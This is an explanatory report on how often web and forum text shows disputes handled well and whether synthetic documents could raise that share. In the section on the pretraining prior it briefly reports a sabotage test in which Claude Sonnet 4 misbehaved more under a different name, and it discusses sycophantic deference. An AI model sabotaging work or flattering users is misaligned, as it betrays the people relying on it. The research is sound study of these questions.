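# How often pretraining text shows conflict handled well, and whether synthetic data makes up the shortage

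## What the question means and how text becomes behaviour

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust it to reduce its prediction errors. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all start out this way, before their developers train them to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

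People on the web often dispute each other's edits, criticise each other's work and refuse each other's requests, and some handle these conflicts far better than others. An assistant faces similar conflicts when a user disagrees with it, criticises it or rejects its answer for the fifth time. How it responds may depend partly on how people behave in its training text. If that text contains too few good examples, developers could have a model write more. Few researchers have studied this directly. Most of the relevant experiments measure whether a model generally behaves as its developers intend, so their implications for conflict have to be inferred.

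### What counts as handling a conflict well

A party handles a conflict well when it answers disagreement, criticism or rejection without retaliating or collapsing, deals with the substance, and repairs, settles or leaves the matter civilly. Intentions do not show in a transcript, so the test is whether an observer can point to moves like these:

- acknowledging the other side's point;
- answering its substance;
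- holding a correct position without hostility;
- apologising when wrong;
- accepting a refusal;
- leaving civilly.

No exchange calls for all six moves, since someone who is right has nothing to apologise for. Several of the moves have counterparts in a scheme that *How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) applied to 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors. The scheme ranks rebuttals from name-calling at level 0 to refuting the central point at level 7. It leaves other moves unranked, such as asking questions, suggesting a compromise, conceding and bailing out.

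One of those disputes concerns whether the article on fenugreek should say "a herb" or "an herb". An editor cites Wikipedia's policy on varieties of English, which favours the variety the article used first, and offers to wait a few weeks for other opinions. A second editor replies that the arguments are useless and calls the first a "style warrior". The first admits misreading the issue in earlier edits, restates the policy, waits, makes the change, and hopes that everyone can now drop "this ridiculous matter". That phrase is a little sour, but the first editor passes because they address the policy, concede a mistake and return no insults. The second editor fails, despite opening with the fair point that the policy exists to prevent such quarrels.

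The definition therefore applies to a single party, and an exchange counts if one party meets it. This suits an assistant, which is only one side of a conversation. Measures of how a whole thread ended can miss a party who behaved well in a thread that went badly. *I Beg to Differ* (de Kock and Vlachos, 2021) uses such a measure, taking escalation to mediation as the mark of an unconstructive dispute.

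Two invented exchanges test the other cases. In one, a reviewer tells a programmer, "This is lazy work. You never close the file, so it will crash on any long run." The reviewer is rude but right. The reply "You're right, it leaks; I've fixed it and added a test" passes, and it would still pass if the programmer added that "lazy" was uncalled for. The reply "Nobody asked you" fails because it retaliates and leaves the bug in place. "I'm hopeless at this, I'm deleting the project" isn't hostile, but it also fails because the programmer responds to a complaint about one file by giving up entirely.

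In the other exchange, someone asks the maintainer of a free program for a new feature, and the maintainer declines because of the upkeep. The person can accept the refusal without agreeing with it. Replying "Fair enough, thanks for considering it, I'll keep it in my own copy" passes, and so does asking once whether a smaller version would be welcome. Making the same request a fourth time fails, and so does giving a speech about maintainers who despise their users.

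### Politeness, toxicity and giving in

Automatic tools for scoring conversations mostly look for toxicity, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. A reply can be bad without being toxic, like the programmer's collapse, and it can do damage while staying polite. In the Wikipedia disputes, de Kock and colleagues' annotator marked name-calling 65 times but attacks on the credibility of a person or argument 575 times, and in 119 cases the attack came with a counterargument. A filter tuned to insults would probably let through most of the attacks on credibility.

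Politeness is no better as a stand-in. For *Conversations Gone Alright*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) had annotators pick the more prosocial conversation in each of 2,388 Reddit pairs, meaning the one with more helping, sharing and encouragement. They then checked how well automatic measures agreed with these choices, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. The length of the longest two-person exchange scored 0.62, the share of non-toxic replies 0.34, and average politeness 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suspect that a more precise politeness scorer might do better. The conversations also include plenty of jokes and congratulations, so the result is about good conversation in general and applies only loosely to conflict.

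Giving in is the hardest of the three to tell apart from good handling. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. A sycophantic model, one that defers to the user's view, praises the poem. A dismissive model tells the user they are wrong to like it. A model that handles the disagreement well acknowledges the poem's appeal and then names its flaws, which the paper calls receptive independence. The paper builds on *Conversational receptiveness*, by Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, which found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

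Isley and colleagues also show that engaging with someone's perspective can easily be mismeasured as sycophancy. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, selected ones that said yes, and had a model rewrite them to engage more with the asker's perspective. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet scored markedly higher on existing measures of "social" sycophancy. Anyone using those measures to find well-handled conflict would discard some of the best examples.

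The definition deliberately leaves out hedging, because soft phrasing is a poor guide to whether a conflict was handled well. Yeomans and colleagues count hedging as a sign of receptiveness, but *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) reviews research that found constructive comments hedge less and disagree more openly. Perhaps the first line of work captures how a reply comes across to an opponent, and the second captures what it adds to a discussion.

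### From web text to an assistant

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, often followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers that score well more likely.

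*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering and including some instruction examples. The next stage used long documents. For the larger model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure.

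Midtraining is the least settled of these terms. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that it has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) distinguish it from continued training on specialised text by the general text that stays in the mix. In their experiments, on models of up to a billion parameters, midtraining on code helped with later code tasks and midtraining on mathematics helped with later mathematics tasks, while mismatched or broad instruction data helped very little. They tested nothing like conflict, but if the same pattern held there, generally wholesome text would be a poor substitute for text about disagreements.

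### Why a base model continues a quarrel

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take one context, and let q be the distribution of tokens that follow it in the corpus and p the model's prediction. The average penalty is −Σ q log p. This equals the entropy of q, which the model cannot change, plus a measure of the mismatch between q and p that is zero only when they are the same. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the corpus:

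p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

If eight in ten copies of a jibe are followed by another jibe, the ideal predictor gives a jibe in reply a probability of 80%, regardless of whether that reply is good or bad.

Real models only sometimes come close to this ideal. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training corpus. The match was almost perfect for 20% of a sample of strings of varying length and frequency, but a long tail of cases diverged widely. The formula also doesn't cover new text. Few strings of 20 tokens or more occur twice in a corpus, so a new argument between two strangers has no count to look up, and the model must generalise from similar arguments.

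In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of how text becomes behaviour. To continue a forum discussion accurately, a model has to represent the participants' goals, style and dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations. A hostile opening is evidence about who is speaking and what sort of place the forum is, and the model bases its continuation on that evidence. On this view, post-training refines one of the many characters the model can represent, the Assistant.

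It is easy to observe hostility carrying over from a prompt into a model's output. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave models the openings of toxic and harmless passages to complete. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 98.75% for toxic output after toxic openings and 20.33% after harmless ones. The instruction-trained version scored 62.79% and 2.58%. These are small, older models completing fragments, with no opponent to answer, so the test shows that they continue hostility but doesn't measure whether they can repair a conflict.

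Post-training also moves a model's behaviour away from typical human behaviour more generally. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of some 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, though it was larger in newer generations. Laboratory tasks are very different from quarrels, but the finding is a reason not to infer an assistant's manners directly from those in web text.

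The web's remaining influence is called the pretraining prior, which is the behaviour a model predicts for a character or situation based on its pretraining text, before post-training changes it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model tends to revert to this prior in situations that its safety training didn't cover. In one of the paper's tests, a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI was given a different name, as if it had stepped out of the trained character. When a user instead harshly criticises an assistant's work, the relevant prior might come from forum fights, customer-service transcripts or science fiction, and it is not obvious which.

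### Two rates that are easy to confuse

"Good examples are rare" can mean that few documents contain one, or that few of the conflicts in the text go well. The share of documents that contain a good example roughly determines how much of the training signal comes from such text. The share of conflicts that go well determines what a model should predict once a conflict has begun. In a corpus of gardening manuals with a handful of disputes, all handled graciously, the first share would be very low and the second high.

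An invented corpus shows how much the rates can differ, and what happens when a developer adds 10,000 synthetic documents. A language model has written these documents in the style of ordinary web pages, and each shows someone handling a conflict well.

| | Documents | With a conflict | Handled well | Share of documents | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
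| After | 1,010,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 1.2% | 40% |

Adding 1% to the corpus quadruples the share of conflicts that go well, from 10% to 40%. But the 40% applies to an ordinary quarrel only if the model pools the new cases with the old. The context in the counting formula includes the style of the preceding text, and generated text often has a recognisable style. A model could therefore learn that people make up in this sort of document but still not on forums. Let λ be the weight that a synthetic case carries when the model predicts an ordinary conflict, from 0 for none to 1 for full pooling. The expected share is then (2,000 + 10,000λ) / (20,000 + 10,000λ), which is 40% at λ = 1, about 18% at λ = 0.2, and the original 10% at λ = 0. Experiments that add documents to real training runs are in effect attempts to measure λ, though none is described that way. Kutasov and colleagues also warn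 that a model may learn to recite a text about good conduct without acting on it.

### Three claims

The case for synthetic conflict data rests on three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. The first is that good examples are rare, which has to be checked by counting, separately for each rate. The second is that this rarity affects the model's dispositions. It might not if post-training overrides the pretraining prior in the situations that matter, or if a few thousand good examples are enough for a model to learn the behaviour and post-training only has to elicit it. The third is that synthetic text can make up for the shortage. For that, the model has to treat generated cases like real ones, and the effect has to survive all later training.

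## How disputes on Wikipedia and Reddit end

Wikipedia and Reddit keep public records of millions of arguments, so researchers can count how people behave in them. Open attacks are rarer than the web's reputation suggests. But many disputes simply stop, and nobody seems to have counted how often the people involved apologise or make up. Most of the researchers wanted to predict trouble and chose conversations for that purpose, so many of the figures they report don't measure how common a behaviour is.

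### Conversations that turned into attacks

Every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss changes to it. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) reassembled roughly 50 million of these conversations, on 16 million pages, from the site's edit history. They were looking for conversations in which two people start out civil and one of them later makes a personal attack.

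Attacks are too rare to find by reading at random, so the researchers first used an automatic classifier to pick out conversations in which the early comments scored low for toxicity and a later one scored high. Three crowdworkers then read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14% in which all three saw a personal attack at the end. Further crowdworkers removed conversations that had been rude before the attack. The researchers then matched each remaining conversation with one that stayed civil on the same talk page, as close in time as they could find, so that a difference in topic wouldn't explain the difference in outcome. They ended up with 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each.

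Half of those conversations end in an attack only because the researchers paired each one that did with one that stayed civil. The 14% isn't a base rate either, because the classifier had already filtered out conversations that looked harmless. Finding out how often civil conversations end in an attack would require reading a random sample of the 50 million.

The civil half of the collection is also unusual. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) note in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that the filtering removed conversations with any rude comment before the last one. A quarrel that flared up and then cooled down is therefore unlikely to appear. Much of the later research on failing conversations relies on this collection, which contains few examples of repair.

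### Moves towards an attack and away from one

Two of the talk-page conversations concern the Dyatlov Pass incident, the unexplained deaths of a group of Soviet hikers in 1959. In one, an editor asks why the article doesn't mention a supposed clash with a foreign intelligence group, but admits that the theory has weak points. Another editor replies by asking whether "we should put a bad source in the article because it exists". In the other, an editor asks whether a newspaper is reliable, worries that the article relies on it too much, and offers to look for other sources. Someone replies that the paper is probably as reliable as any other mainstream one.

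One of these conversations ended with an editor asking another, "What the hell is wrong with you?" The paper leaves readers to guess which, but its findings suggest it was the first. In that conversation, the opening question sounds like an accusation, and the reply ignores the first editor's admission and makes their view sound silly. In the second, the opening comment raises a doubt and proposes to do something about it, and the reply answers the question.

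Across the whole collection, conversations that ended in an attack more often began with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you". Those that stayed civil more often began with greetings, thanks or hedges such as "it seems". These signals are weak. Given only the first comment and its reply, a classifier built on them identified which conversation in a pair would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human volunteers managed 72% on a smaller set. The results are correlations, so a softer opening might not have kept a conversation civil if the person who started it was already angry.

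*I Beg to Differ* reproduces an exchange about Wikipedia's article on climate change denial in which two editors keep a disagreement from escalating. One had undone the other's edit with the explanation, "Two lots of infuding are not needed." The second editor asks what "infuding" means, explains that the edit dealt with a different point, and says a better wording would be welcome. The first replies, "I haven't the foggiest what word I was thinking of", promises to take more care, and repeats the original objection with a reason.

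Neither editor gives way on the wording, but both handle the disagreement well. The second editor could easily have turned the question about the garbled word into a jibe, and the first could have replied defensively. The first editor loses very little by admitting the slip, and doing so keeps the argument on the disputed sentence.

### Disputes that went to mediation

De Kock and Vlachos found their 7,425 disputes by looking for the tags that editors add to an article when they contest its accuracy or neutrality, then matching each tag to the nearest relevant conversation on the talk page. The sample isn't random. They required at least five comments, which excludes disputes that editors settled quickly. They also dropped conversations of more than 50 comments because these were often flame wars, so the sample is missing some of the worst behaviour.

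For examples of failure, De Kock and Vlachos turned to a noticeboard where editors can ask a volunteer to mediate. Of the 2,520 requests in its archive, 2,134 received a "general closure", often because the parties hadn't discussed the matter enough first. Volunteers mediated the other 386, closing 237 as successes and 149 as failures. De Kock and Vlachos could trace 201 disputes from the talk page to mediation, and labelled these unconstructive.

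This is a rough proxy. Volunteers recorded success in 61% of the 386 mediations, so many of the supposed failures ended well with some help, and asking for that help is arguably a good way to handle a dispute. Disputes can also count as constructive even if the editors gave up in disgust or had never heard of the noticeboard. The researchers read 35 of the conversations and agreed with the label in 25. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The 201 escalated disputes make up less than 3% of the collection, but the rest did not necessarily go well.

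The study's more useful finding is that toxicity scores alone predicted escalation only slightly better than random guessing. On a scale where a perfect forecast would score 1, guessing scored 0.12, a model that used only toxicity scores got 0.14, and one that used politeness markers got 0.23. The best model, which read the whole conversation and the editors' notes on their edits, got 0.40. A corpus cleaned of toxic comments could therefore still contain many disputes that the participants failed to resolve.

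Disputes that escalated contained more uses of "you" and more citations of Wikipedia policy, while those that did not escalate contained more hedging. The link between citing policy and escalation is a little surprising, since the editor in the fenugreek dispute cited policy and behaved well. De Kock and Vlachos suggest that citing rules can signal unwillingness to compromise. In one conversation they followed comment by comment, the two sides were confrontational for the first seven comments. One side proposed a compromise in the ninth, and the predicted risk of escalation fell when the other accepted it in the twelfth.

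### Disputes that stop without being resolved

A dispute stops when people no longer post about it, but it is resolved only if they settle the question, either by agreeing or through someone they accept as a judge. Wikipedia's requests for comment show the difference. Editors who can't settle something on a talk page can use one to invite the wider community to discuss it, and an uninvolved editor may then close the discussion with a summary of the outcome. A bot removes the invitation after 30 days, even if no one has closed the discussion.

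Jane Im and colleagues studied about 7,000 of these requests, made between 2011 and 2017. *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an MIT CSAIL news article about the work, reports that editors formally closed 57% of the requests, about 10% ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed, and about a third went stale. The researchers aimed to collect every request, and Im's published dataset, *rfc.sql* (2018), contains 7,316, so sampling error isn't a concern. But editors had already failed to settle each of these disputes once, so the rates for ordinary disagreements could be quite different.

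Discussions can go stale even when people behave well. Some went stale because bickering made them too long for anyone to want to read and close, but others did because the proposal was badly explained or the topic interested few outsiders. Formal closure doesn't show how people behaved either, since the losing side may have accepted the result graciously or left angrily. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) found that on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, an uninvolved editor may close a discussion without consensus and leave the issue unresolved.

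How a dispute appears to have ended also depends on when a researcher looks. *There is No Deadline* (2012) lists talk-page discussions that ran for years, including one about pi that lasted nearly seven years and one about Led Zeppelin that lasted seven, so a dispute that looks abandoned may only be paused. *I Beg to Differ* also describes disputes that seemed settled until new edits restarted them.

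Disputes on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum can have an unusually clear ending. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta" and explain why. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers nearly all the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, more than 20,000 in total. Of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster, 70% ended without a delta.

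Even in a moderated forum where people sign up to have their views challenged, only about three in ten busy discussions produced an acknowledged change of mind. In back-and-forth exchanges where the challenger had replied five times, the poster acknowledged a change of mind in about one case in 3,000, and in none of the 129 longer exchanges.

People can handle a disagreement well without persuading each other. In one example from the paper, the original poster and a challenger argue at length about tontines, pooled funds whose annual payouts go to the surviving members. Neither yields, and both remain polite. The exchange earns no delta, though both sides meet the definition of good handling. The delta may also miss smaller shifts in opinion. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that it is all or nothing and depends entirely on the original poster.

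### How common attacks, thanks and admissions are

The most reliable figure for hostility comes from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), which had about ten people judge each of 37,611 randomly sampled comments from Wikipedia talk pages. A majority saw a personal attack in 0.9% of the comments. This per-comment rate doesn't translate directly into a rate per conversation. If attacks fell at random, 8.6% of ten-comment threads would contain at least one, but attacks tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

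Nearly 80% of the attacks in 2015 came from people who made fewer than five that year, so banning a few persistent offenders wouldn't prevent most attacks. Anonymous users attacked about six times as often per comment as registered users, but made less than half of the attacks.

Bao and colleagues studied about 26 million Reddit conversations from 2017, counting a top-level comment and everything beneath it as one conversation. About 14% contained a toxic reply and 2.4% a highly toxic one. Expressions of thanks appeared in 11%, and compliments in less than 0.5%. These percentages are only approximate for the whole site, because part of the dataset is a random split of that year's conversations but another part caps the number from each forum.

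The researchers detected thanks by searching for phrases such as "thank you", which people also use sarcastically or when someone sends them a link. Comparing the 11% with the 14% therefore doesn't establish that gratitude is almost as common as hostility. The figures show that polite exchanges are plentiful on Reddit, but not how often they follow a disagreement.

None of these studies reports how often people apologise. The software behind *I Beg to Differ* detects apologies as one of its politeness markers, but the paper gives no rate for them. The closest thing to a count of admitted error is the number of deltas. *ARGUS* (2026) counts 11,643 in a cleaned version of Tan and colleagues' data. The full collection has about 1.26 million posts and comments, so there is slightly less than one delta per hundred posts and comments, though this is only an estimate because the two papers prepared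 the data differently. Such admissions are presumably rarer elsewhere, since ChangeMyView exists to produce them.

### What follows a hostile comment

To predict the next comment in a quarrel, a model has to learn what people usually do after someone turns hostile. Wulczyn and colleagues found that 15.6% of the comments immediately before or after an attack on the same page were attacks too, compared with 0.7% of the comments next to a harmless one. They used all human comments on Wikipedia discussion pages from 2015, labelled by a classifier that makes a fair number of mistakes.

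An attack therefore makes another one nearby about 22 times as likely, yet around 84% of the nearby comments aren't attacks. That is a reason to doubt that hostile text teaches a model only to retaliate. But some of those comments may be unrelated to the quarrel, and an editor who ignores an insult hasn't necessarily dealt with the dispute.

In a random sample of more than 85,300 Twitter conversations, *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that when the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic, the conversation tended to be more toxic overall. On Reddit, *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity generally fades within two or three levels of replies. This could be because people calm down or because the target leaves.

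*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) found that toxic replies came more often from people with no social connection to the person they were answering. The study covered 1.18 million conversations around news outlets and election candidates, which were not a random sample. Wikipedia editors who work on the same article for years have more reason to resolve their disputes.

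Behaviour also changes over time, so the age of a text may affect what a model learns from it. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) examined nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they used either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Other habits may be more stable, as Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*.

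The best evidence that tense conversations recover comes from attempts to forecast derailment, when a conversation turns into personal attacks. A forecasting model reads one comment at a time and raises an alarm once the estimated risk passes a threshold. Kim and colleagues tested such a model on ChangeMyView, where moderators' decisions about rudeness show which conversations derailed. The estimated risk fell with the next comment after 61% of the alarms in a sample of 84 conversations and 55% of those in the full test set.

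The researchers made derailed conversations half of the set, so these aren't recovery rates for Reddit. They also left out cases where the next comment was the attack itself or the end of the conversation, and the risk is the model's own estimate. Still, people seem to sense when a tense moment will pass. Nine volunteers playing the same forecasting game had similar overall accuracy to the model, but by their second round they raised false alarms in only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%.

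Kim and colleagues then used a language model to generate possible next replies, and held back the alarm if enough of them looked calm. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% with no loss of accuracy. When the system held back, the real replies often included phrases like "would argue that" or discussed what a word meant. When it raised the alarm, they more often included "people like you" or "you sound like". Repair therefore has recognisable language that a developer could search for.

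Some disputes may end badly because of inattention more than ill will. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes an experiment in which ChangeMyView users installed a tool that could warn them when a conversation looked likely to turn uncivil. The researchers switched the warnings on and off at random. When people saw a warning, they spent 9% longer on their replies and tended to edit them in ways that lowered the estimated risk of incivility, whereas edits made without a warning tended to raise it. The effects were small and concerned drafts, so they don't show that more conversations ended well.

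### Rejection in open-source projects

Open-source software is a good source of examples of people having their work criticized or rejected. Contributors submit changes to a program as pull requests, and maintainers review them. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found that some requests stall because the people involved disagree about the design, or because maintainers keep changing what they want or never make it clear. The paper recommends that maintainers give a concrete checklist when they ask for revisions and a clear explanation when they close a request.

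*Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025) found that when developers refused a feature request and closed it without asking for clarification, they usually explained why, but sometimes gave no reason. In three of the 50 requests in the dataset, the reason was a privacy or legal concern.

Both papers deal mainly with how maintainers behave. Neither reports how many contributors accept a refusal, argue, or give up on the project, which are the responses a model would need to learn from. These responses would be hard to count because someone who takes a rejection well may not reply, while someone who takes it badly may write several paragraphs.

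### What the record leaves out

Silence is ambiguous in other disputes too. An editor who stops replying might be persuaded, tired or furious, and the page looks the same in each case. People also settle quarrels by email or in private chat, and then the public page shows only the argument. Even a public apology can disappear from the page. Wulczyn and colleagues note that editors often clear comments from their own talk pages after reading them.

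Moderation removes some of the most hostile comments. Personal attacks on Wikipedia usually disappear from the page quickly, although only about 18% led to a warning or block for the author within a week. Wulczyn and colleagues could count the attacks because they used the full edit history, as Zhang and colleagues did. On Reddit, Bao and colleagues excluded conversations whose opening comment a moderator had removed.

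A program that collects web pages for training data normally copies each page as it is that day, without its history. It will miss many of the worst comments and some of the apologies, and no one seems to have measured which loss is greater.

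## What audits of web corpora count and what they leave out

Wikipedia and Reddit supply only part of the text that models learn from. Much of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, which developers clean and filter to make training corpora such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma. Researchers who audit these corpora mostly look for harmful text or sort pages by subject. Nobody seems to have counted apologies, reconciliations or criticism taken well, so the claim that training text has few examples of conflict handled well is untested.

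### How much of the web is toxic

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb by five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm. A page is "toxic" if it promotes one of these harms and "topical" if it only discusses one, so a history of riots is topical and a page urging racial hatred is toxic.

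| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any kind | 4.1% | 2.11% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, any kind | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Very little of this concerns conflict. Sexual content makes up about half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl, and the largest group in FineWeb is self-inflicted harm, which is mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The hate and violence category comes closest, but it is for pages that promote racial hatred, endorse terrorism or run harassment campaigns. An argument in which two neighbours insult each other would probably not qualify. Hostile arguments could therefore be much more common than 0.2% or 0.3%.

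The hate and violence figures are also among the least reliable. Two experts labelled 491 pages to check the model. Overall, 87% of the pages it flagged as toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, those figures fell to 73% and 61%, partly because the model mislabelled news reports of hateful acts as hateful. The researchers chose the 491 pages to include many harmful ones, so the model's accuracy on random pages could differ.

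### One corpus, three answers

Estimates of toxicity depend heavily on the detector. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora using a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and Twitter, and a list of possibly offensive words. The classifier found toxic language in 5.75% of C4's documents, while the word list found it in 0.01%. Mendu and colleagues' figure for the same corpus was 2.11%.

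The word list matched so little text because C4's creators had already used a similar list to remove pages. That filter left in hostility expressed in ordinary language, such as "Nobody asked you." Word lists can't detect such hostility, which is a serious limitation for measuring conflict.

The classifier has a different problem. It is more likely to wrongly flag long documents, because Elazar and colleagues ran it on each sentence separately and called a document toxic if it flagged even one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in a thousand, it would flag about 1% of harmless ten-sentence pages but 18% of harmless 200-sentence papers. Document lengths differ about that much in practice. The median is 227 tokens in C4 and 4,582 in peS2o, a collection of academic papers. The word list, which also needed only one match, flagged 17% of the papers in peS2o, the highest share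 of any corpus, presumably because the papers are long rather than because academics are ruder.

Other studies disagree just as much. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. That is at least ten times the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues found for hate and violence, though the two teams used different definitions and detectors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to score documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) in a sample of the Dolma 3 mix, part of the training data for Olmo 3. Documents scoring 3 or more made up 5.5% of the tokens, which isn't comparable with a percentage of pages.

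Rare material can still be plentiful in a large corpus. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimate, as a lower bound, that Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, including direct calls for violence. Examples of conflict handled well could likewise make up a tiny share of the corpus and still number more than any person could read in a lifetime.

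### Where arguments could appear

Toxicity audits don't show how much of a corpus consists of people talking to each other. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for that. It sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats and 24 topics, and measures how the mix changes when developers apply either of two popular quality filters, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext.

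| Kind of text | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Any format, on the topic of social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

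Forums and comment sections make up about 9% of the cleaned text. They probably contain most of the conversations in a corpus like this, although a blog post with an argument in its comments would normally count as a blog. Fiction is at most 1.9%, because that figure covers all creative writing, including poems and song lyrics. Developers often add books separately, which would raise fiction's share.

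Advice has no category of its own, so a letter to an advice columnist might count as a blog post, a question-and-answer page or professional nonfiction. The nearest measure is the social life topic, which covers family, friends, relationships and community.

The smaller percentages are approximate. Wettig and colleagues had a large model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to label the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time overall, but only 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement.

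### What quality filters remove

The two filters have opposite effects because they select for different things. FineWeb-Edu rates a page's educational value, so it favours encyclopedia articles and academic writing. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection. According to Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), that collection combines OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, with posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. That mix probably helps explain why the filter favours forums.

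The percentages understate how much text the filters remove. Wettig and colleagues kept only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens with each filter. The shares in the table, applied to those totals, imply that FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 8% of the text from forums and comment sections and 4% of the text about social life. DCLM-fasttext, which favours forums, kept about 22% and 14%.

In one experiment, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked the documents within each category at random. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. DCLM-fasttext therefore seems to gain more from choosing particular documents within a category. Because its reference collection is full of explanations, it may tend to keep threads in which someone patiently answers a question. Those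 threads would be civil, but many would contain no disagreement.

### Looking for good conduct

The closest thing to an audit of conflict is *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, by Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026). They scored about 13 million passages from Dolma on features of storytelling, including how central conflict is to the passage, rated from 1 to 5. Their definition of conflict covers tension between people, inner struggles, and struggles against institutions or the physical environment, so a passage about climbing a mountain in a storm could score as highly as one about arguing with a colleague.

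None of the features records how a conflict ends. The passages are only three sentences long, so most would stop before anyone could apologise. Johnson and colleagues also chose more passages that read like stories, so even a count of conflicts in their dataset wouldn't give the rate for the whole corpus.

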